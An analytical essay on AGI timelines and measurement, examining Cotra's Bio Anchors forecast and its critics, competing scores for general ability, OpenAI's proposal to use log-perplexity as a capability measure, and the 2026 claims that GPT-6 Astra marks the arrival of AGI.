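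These assumptions gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How much the halving time matters

If the requirement halves every 30 months, the middle of Cotra's range, it halves four times in ten years and so falls 16-fold. At Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, it falls about 180-fold. At eight months, the rate the Epoch team later estimated for language models, it falls about 33,000-fold.

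A simplified version of Cotra's calculation starts with GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is 3 × 10^11 times as much, or about 38 doublings. Cotra's long-run rates add 0.5 doublings a year from spending and 0.4 from cheaper hardware, so physical compute grows 1.87× a year. Better algorithms add another 0.4, for a total of 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 29 years, which gives a date of 2049, close to Cotra's own median.

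The table shows the same calculation with other halving times and with a faster growth rate for physical compute, 3.6× a year. The blogger Scott Alexander takes that rate from Epoch AI's data in his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026).

| Growth in physical compute | 30-month halving | 16-month halving | 8-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87× a year | 2049 | 2043 | 2036 |
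| 3.6× a year | 2037 | 2035 | 2031 |

If physical compute grows at Cotra's rate, changing the halving time from 30 months to eight brings the date forward by 13 years. About six of those years come from her lengthening the 16-month figure to 30, and the other seven from going from 16 months to eight. If physical compute grows 3.6× a year, the same change brings the date forward by less than six years, because larger training runs close much of the gap anyway.

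Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one raises the requirement 100,000-fold, but at 1.3 doublings a year this also delays the date by only about 13 years. The number Cotra had spent the least time on therefore affected the date about as much as the horizon length, which she considered the most uncertain.

The simplified calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings, the jump in spending she expected before 2025, and the spread across the anchors, so the differences between the dates are more informative than the dates.

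### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Epoch AI's comparison of AI forecasts lists her revised probability for 2050 as 60%, compared with 47% in the 2020 model.

The most important reason she gave was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in scientific research. By 2022 she thought the model only needed to automate most of the work in machine-learning research, because AI systems that sped up AI research would soon lead to systems that could automate the rest of science. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought short-horizon training might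 be enough for it.

She also corrected the price of compute, since a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many useful operations as she had assumed. In the simplified calculation, a tenfold correction moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier. She thought that growing investment and help from AI systems could make both hardware and software improve faster than she had projected, but she did not simply shorten the halving time for algorithms. Much of the ten-year revision therefore came from a change in her view of what the machine would have to do.

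### Which parameter was wrong

Alexander thinks Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute but was badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, while he uses an estimate of 200%, or 3× a year. He suggests that by 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the most advanced systems still had much more room for gains. He thinks correcting this one number would have brought her forecast very close to those of 2026.

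Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year and that it grew 10.7×. The 3.6× may be a mistake, because Cotra's long-run rates multiply to only about 2.5× (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32), and Alexander also gives 3.6× as the actual growth in physical compute alone. If 2.5× is right, algorithms account for a little over half of the underestimate, measured in doublings. The rest comes from physical compute, including the growing length of training runs, which Cotra had left out. The simplified calculation gives a similar split. Correcting only the algorithms moves the date from 2049 to 2036, correcting only physical compute moves it to 2037, and correcting both moves it to 2031.

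The figure of 3× a year may also be too high for this purpose. It matches the Epoch team's estimate for 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in that period to the Transformer. Cotra measured progress from the algorithms of 2020, which already included the Transformer. However, estimates that include post-training tend to be higher than 3×.

As further support, Alexander cites a 2025 calculation by John Crox, who updated a later model by Tom Davidson and got a date of 2030. Davidson's model takes its compute requirement from Cotra's method, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, but adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. But the faster growth rates alone moved Crox's date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his estimate that 2024 systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

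Alexander also credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research with an earlier criticism of Cotra's model. Hobbhahn argued that it was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times of price and algorithms instead of ranges that could change over time. A range that included eight months would have put more probability on the 2030s, even if its middle value had stayed at 30 months.

### Yudkowsky's objection

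Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the compute a task requires depends on the software, so nobody can know how much it needs before the software exists. The brain's computation shows what the brain's methods need, and a machine might use quite different methods.

The maximum subarray problem shows how large the error could be. An estimate made in 1980, before Kadane found his method, would have been a trillion times too high for a list of a million numbers.

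Yudkowsky expected AI to go through changes of this kind, which a steady halving time would not capture. Alexander compares them to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920. Yudkowsky thought so many people were looking for new methods that someone would probably find one long before the 2050s. *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, describes the nearest Yudkowsky came to an anchor of his own. He placed the right figure for training somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which a brain learns as much as it can from limited experience. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end, so he thought Cotra's approach was more likely to give dates that were too late than too early.

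*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to the retrospective, explains the objection by describing how errors combine. If an estimate is the product of five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel. The result is typically wrong by a factor of a little under five, which is often good enough. But if one of the guesses has no connection to the truth, the result is unreliable no matter how carefully the other four are made.

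Cotra's defenders replied that software progress has been regular enough to measure. Carl Shulman pointed to experiments that ran old and new programs on different hardware. In a chess comparison that Christiano had commissioned, the newer program Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power used by the winner, Fritz. Modern hardware would have made winning far more than 1,000 times cheaper. If gains like these come at a fairly steady rate, forecasters can extrapolate them without knowing what the next invention will be.

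But the chess comparison gives a very different answer for the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs could barely reach it with any realistic amount of hardware. Yudkowsky's objection applies to this kind of case. A requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP "with 2020 algorithms" makes sense only if those algorithms could do the job with some amount of computation. Experiments on past programs can't establish that, and the 10% probability Cotra gave to all the anchors being too low was a rough allowance for the possibility that 2020 algorithms couldn't do it.

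In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander highlights another problem that a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, had pointed out. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Some of her evidence came from comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But at Cotra's halving time, algorithms improve 256-fold in 20 years, so the year the estimate applies to matters a great deal.

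### The record since 2020

Cotra expected progress to be fairly smooth and to come mainly from more compute, and the evidence so far supports her. Alexander points out that scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this by pointing to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. GPT-5 probably had at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had about 100 times as much as the one before, so much of GPT-5's improvement must have come from elsewhere. Alexander agrees that test-time compute matters but thinks it is too small a change to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. His reading seems better, because models that reason at length are still large neural networks trained on text. But their success shows that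 training compute alone is no longer an adequate measure of progress.

Most forecasters in 2026 expect AGI well before 2050, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. Alexander credits him with arguing that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before the 2050s, an argument that did not depend on a new paradigm arriving.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method but agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard. Epoch AI's summary explains that the method could provide a rough upper limit because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, and if it would work by a certain date, people may well find an easier way sooner. Yudkowsky's complaint that the method gives late dates is compatible with this use. But Cotra also published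 a median and a full set of probabilities, and by Alexander's account she gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

Data from the years since 2020 can be used to check Cotra's growth rates, but not her anchors. No AI has yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so nobody knows how much compute it takes to train one that would. Alexander judges her median mainly against newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. Even if transformative AI became affordable in 2029, that by itself would not refute her model, which gave almost an 8% chance of it happening before 2030.

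Alexander defends the anchors by saying that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The simplified calculation, which used only the medium-horizon anchor, did come within a few years of Cotra's median. But this shows only that the average is stable. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares it to an economic forecast that includes both the Second Coming and a visit from generous aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the economist's work. The medium-horizon estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, and no measurement so far would have revealed the error.

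## Scores for general ability

To judge how close existing models are to AGI, a forecaster has to measure what they can do, not just the compute used to train them, and choose the score that would count as AGI. Most proposals compare machines with people across a list of mental abilities. OpenAI prefers a single number for how well a model predicts text.

### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. This covers abilities that such adults commonly have, not the combined expertise of every doctor, lawyer and engineer. They call this human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and do not offer their score as a predictor of automation. They leave out physical skills, although one of the paper's 33 authors, Gary Marcus, had proposed cooking in an arbitrary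 kitchen as a test of general intelligence.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, if people who are good at repeating lists of digits are also good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. Nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow this theory or a similar one.

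The score has ten domains, each worth 10%, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics and useless at everything else gets 10%.

| Domain | Examples of what testers look for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
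| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating a short list; following a long video | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly; not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
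| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain contains narrower abilities that are marked separately. General knowledge has five parts worth 2% each. A tester might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or what net force acts on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 metres per second (zero). Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand and add the best benchmarks then available. This makes the score harder to train for and slower to go out of date, but two testers who choose different questions may get different results.

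A third of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

Tests borrowed from psychology may mislead when used on language models. A test for humans can be short because a person's abilities tend to go together, so answers to a few questions predict answers to many others fairly well. A language model may answer the sampled questions correctly and fail on similar ones that most adults would find no harder. Evidence that a test has predictive value for humans is therefore not enough, and its predictive value for machines has to be established separately.

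### The empty domain

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests include retelling the gist of a story, exactly repeating a short sequence after a delay, and applying a user's earlier correction without a reminder.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. An office worker with this limitation would arrive every morning remembering school and university but nothing about the job.

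Developers can work around the problem with software that saves notes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Up to ten points depend on whether these notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities and avoid tasks that a system can solve by compensating for an ability it lacks. This suggests that notes should not earn full marks. Burnell and colleagues would presumably accept the notes, because they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools.

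GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, so the 57% describes the state of the art in 2025. The score also depends on how the domains are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the same answers would give GPT-5 about 44%.

### How an average hides a gap

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a simple average lets exceptional strengths make up for severe weaknesses. GPT-5, for example, scored over 50% although it could not store new memories at all. Fourati argues that the weakest part often limits a whole system because abilities depend on one another. A person with poor working memory, for instance, struggles to reason through a long argument.

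The alternative is a mean that penalizes uneven scores. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. Halving any one score lowers it by about 7%, whether the score falls from 90 to 45 or from 2 to 1. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes unevenness more heavily.

Suppose an invented system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains, and its score in the tenth varies.

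| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 81 | 23 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is almost the same whether a system is weak in one domain or lacks that ability altogether. The geometric mean drops to zero if the score in that domain is exactly zero, but most of the drop occurs as the score falls from 1 to 0, a range in which no practical test could distinguish two systems.

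All three are cases of one formula, in which a number *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages the result over every *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

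Because a single zero would reduce the stricter means to zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the results depend heavily on the number chosen. With the published domain scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if zeros are replaced with one millionth of full marks, and about 39% if they are replaced with one hundredth.

The strict means also make small improvements look large. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage. Its average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump to about 54%.

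In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the roughly 10% and 18% that its strongest versions scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another difficult benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzle-writers made them, and there is no reason for it to match a mean of ten domain scores.

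A bigger problem with the geometric mean is that some people also lack one of the abilities. A blind mathematician would score close to zero for visual processing. This would lower her average by at most 10 points, but it could reduce her geometric mean to zero, which is an absurd score for her general ability. Fourati is right that 57% makes GPT-5 look more rounded than it was, but a person or system can lack one ability and keep the others, and how much the gap matters depends on the work. The ten separate scores are more informative than any of the means.

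Both measures reach 100% only when every domain does, since no domain score can exceed 100%. But extrapolating from them gives different dates. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart. In that time the average rose 30 points, and at the same pace it would gain the remaining 43 by early 2029. Fourati's measure rose 17 points and would need until about 2036 to gain the remaining 76. Two data points are too few for a real forecast, but the seven-year difference comes entirely from how the measures combine the domain scores, since the models, the tests and the end point are the same.

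### Comparison with a sample of people

In 2023, Morris and colleagues defined levels of AGI using thresholds such as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but did not include the tests needed to apply them. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to make those measurements.

Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

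In the evaluation, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of educated adults. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, so the dispute about averages does not arise.

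A percentile shows how a system ranks against people, but not how large the difference in ability is. Suppose most adults score between 90 and 95 out of 100 on a test of perception. A system that scores 89 would rank below nearly everyone, though its users might never notice the difference. On a test where adults' scores range from 10 to 90, the same rank would mean a serious deficiency.

Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles. In the first, the system falls below the human median in at least one of ten faculties and will probably struggle in some real settings. In the second, it beats the median in all ten, and in the third, it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. They do not say that any of these is AGI. Even for the third, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because a practical sample of people will not contain the full range of human ability.

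Fewer than half of people would beat the median in all ten faculties, unless the same people came out on top every time. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would manage it. The actual proportion is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A forecaster who makes this profile the condition for AGI therefore sets a standard that most of the human sample could not meet. The 2023 levels are more lenient in this respect because they require a given performance on most tasks, not in every faculty, though they compare the system with skilled people.

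The framework leaves other choices open. Testers could average the scores for the tasks within a faculty, or combine them with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. They also have to decide how to handle noise, because a system can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

The most important problem is that many of the tests do not exist. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they consider many of the good existing benchmarks unreliable because the questions are public. Learning is close to the ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, so tests are lacking in an area where current systems may be weakest. Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for imaginary systems. Hendrycks and colleagues have actual scores, but Burnell and colleagues criticise their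 work and other earlier attempts for covering too little of human cognition and lacking a robust comparison with people.

The two lists also treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of the ten domains, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. If a company moved a model to faster chips, the model's score on the first list could rise with no improvement in the software.

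### OpenAI's one number

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by log-perplexity on held-out text, which is text the models did not train on. This measure, also called the pretraining loss, does not depend on a list of abilities. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that later methods such as prompting and further training mostly draw them out. If so, better prediction means that pretraining is producing more capable models. Benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve, since a test that was hard for GPT-3 is too easy to measure GPT-6, whereas researchers can go on measuring prediction.

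*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester then repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% to the correct tokens in a three-token passage. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.07. That corresponds to a typical probability of 34%, the geometric mean of the three. As with Fourati's measure, one very bad result has a large effect, so a model scores much worse when it is confident and wrong.

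OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models have scored below 0.8, and Pachocki gives about 0.76 for a model that began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. The scores of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

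Those changes are small compared with the difference between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a system that does new mathematics. Pachocki attributes this to new abilities emerging as prediction improves, and he stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value of log-perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account of the mathematical results but doubts that it proves much about the cause. Everything about these models was improving over the same years, so log-perplexity and mathematical ability would have improved together even if neither caused the other.

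### Flat loss and rising ability

OpenAI's curve is very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Cotra, who made the Bio Anchors forecast, and her colleagues wrote the analysis for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

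Even 0.022 overstates the progress in the middle of the period. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within a few months of each other. As thezvi points out, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

Yet models improved greatly in those three years. Most of the gains came from post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. In one common form, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's number doesn't reflect these gains, because researchers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning. It also records only the probability the model assigns to each next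 token, so the model has no chance to reason first.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection when he replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development. Kaplan compared OpenAI's log-perplexities with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he used.

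| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3, a later reasoning model | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores span 22 points. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. An agreement among developers never to go below a loss of 0.88 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

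The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, as one would expect if better prediction brings more ability. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect high ability, but ability may also rise while loss stays the same. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of what happened between 2023 and 2025.

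### Whether the curve can be trusted

Some of the flat stretch could be measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published numbers may not be adjusted for the change.

A switch to longer tokens can hide real progress. Suppose a model's negative logarithms for a passage add up to 270. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens, the average is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 270 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, even if the model predicts the whole passage exactly as well as before. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens avoids this problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that laboratories may need to do this to compare their models.

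The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample also consists entirely of code, so a developer could improve a model's score by adding more code to its training text, even if the model learned nothing more about history or medicine. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a different caution from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that correctly predicts a common mistake in the text gets credit for a good prediction.

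Comparisons between companies are even harder, since they use different tokenizers, training data and test samples. Microsoft made one by running its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published its own curve in December, but used different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

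### Hardware and software in the same curve

Log-perplexity falls both when a laboratory trains a model with more computation and when it uses better methods, so the steep fall in 2026 may not reflect a sudden acceleration in software. Researchers who fit scaling laws can try to separate these two causes only because they know each model's size and training data.

OpenAI has published the dates of the models in this series but no figures for their compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which readers would need to separate the effect of compute from that of research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises a footnote in which OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, without separating the two, and only partly to AI systems automating the work.

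Outsiders cannot reliably estimate how much compute a model took to train. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had estimated. If that is right, better methods contributed more to those models than outsiders had thought. The disclosure is not evidence about OpenAI's models, which may have used much more compute.

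The mixture is an advantage for Pachocki's purpose. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better, though he did not set a first limit or a date. Under a cap on compute, a laboratory could keep improving its models through better algorithms. A cap on log-perplexity would limit pretraining progress from both compute and algorithms, but it would still not cover reinforcement learning.

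### No value for arrival

Log-perplexity has no equivalent of 100%. A score of zero is impossible because some error is unavoidable (the *E* in the scaling law), and nobody knows how large that error is. Mint's *Explained* lists this unknown minimum among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges.

The floor affects how much progress the curve represents. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the error that better models could remove if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability, so a flattening curve would not show that AI had stopped improving.

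Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. This forecast has clear resolution criteria as long as OpenAI keeps publishing the figures. But Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Someone who predicted the exact date of a 0.70 model would still have to wait for the model and test it by other means to find out whether it was an AGI.

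## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Shortly before these claims, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

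### Whether OpenAI declared AGI

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it did, while Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim in the launch materials.

The journalist Frederic Lardinois gives the fullest account of the exchange, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was plainest when asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, answering "For me personally, I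 do think we're there", according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

OpenAI did not declare AGI. Its president gave a personal opinion. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

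Huang's claim was firmer, but it was also his second of the year. For the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Gary Marcus asked in a reply whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Such an incentive wouldn't make the claim false, but Huang gave no evidence to support it.

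### The contract that needed a definition

Brockman's remark about a contract referred to OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under the partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The purpose was to keep the most powerful systems out of one investor's control. But OpenAI had a stake in the decision, because declaring AGI would cut off Microsoft's access to anything newer.

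The companies later needed a test that was easier to check than a board's judgement. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article, repeats a report by The Information that a 2023 contract tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. But profit is weak evidence of generality. A narrow program that designed one very successful drug might pass this test, while a system that could do any office job might fail it if competition forced its price down to the cost of running it.

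In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any developed after AGI, so it had less to lose if the panel confirmed the claim. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the companies announced no test for the panel to apply, and experts disagree about what AGI is.

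OpenAI and Microsoft amended the deal again on 27 April 2026. Under the previous terms, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Under the new terms, they would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Tech Trenches considers it significant that Brockman welcomed the AGI era only 129 days after the amendment.

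The change removed a financial reason for OpenAI to claim AGI, though the timing may suggest that it created one. Before April, a successful declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, so Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. Afterwards, a declaration no longer affected those payments, so nobody needed to check whether Brockman was right. That made it much easier to use the term loosely.

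### OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI has not changed the definition in its charter, under which an AGI must work with a high degree of autonomy and "outperform humans" in most of the work that has economic value. The chatbots of 2023 could not meet this standard. It is looser than the one Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI once used, which required a system to do *all* such work at least as well as people.

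To apply the charter's definition, an assessor first has to decide how to measure "most", for example by jobs or by pay. Suppose a town has 20 software engineers, who earn $150,000 a year each, and 80 care workers, who earn $30,000 each. A machine that outperforms the engineers but cannot do care work covers 20% of the jobs and 56% of the pay, so it does most of the economically valuable work only if the assessor measures by pay. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age that economic value is itself a product of wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

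The charter's definition also does not exclude physical work. Astra operates software, so it cannot lift a patient or repair a roof. If more than half of the work counted is physical, a model like Astra cannot meet the definition without robots, however good it is at other work.

The word "outperform" requires a comparison with people, but most of OpenAI's evidence consists of success rates. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. These scores are useful for measuring progress, but alone they don't show whether an experienced office worker would have done better. Astra also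 failed more than half of the AutomationBench workflows, so it isn't clear that it's ready to work without supervision.

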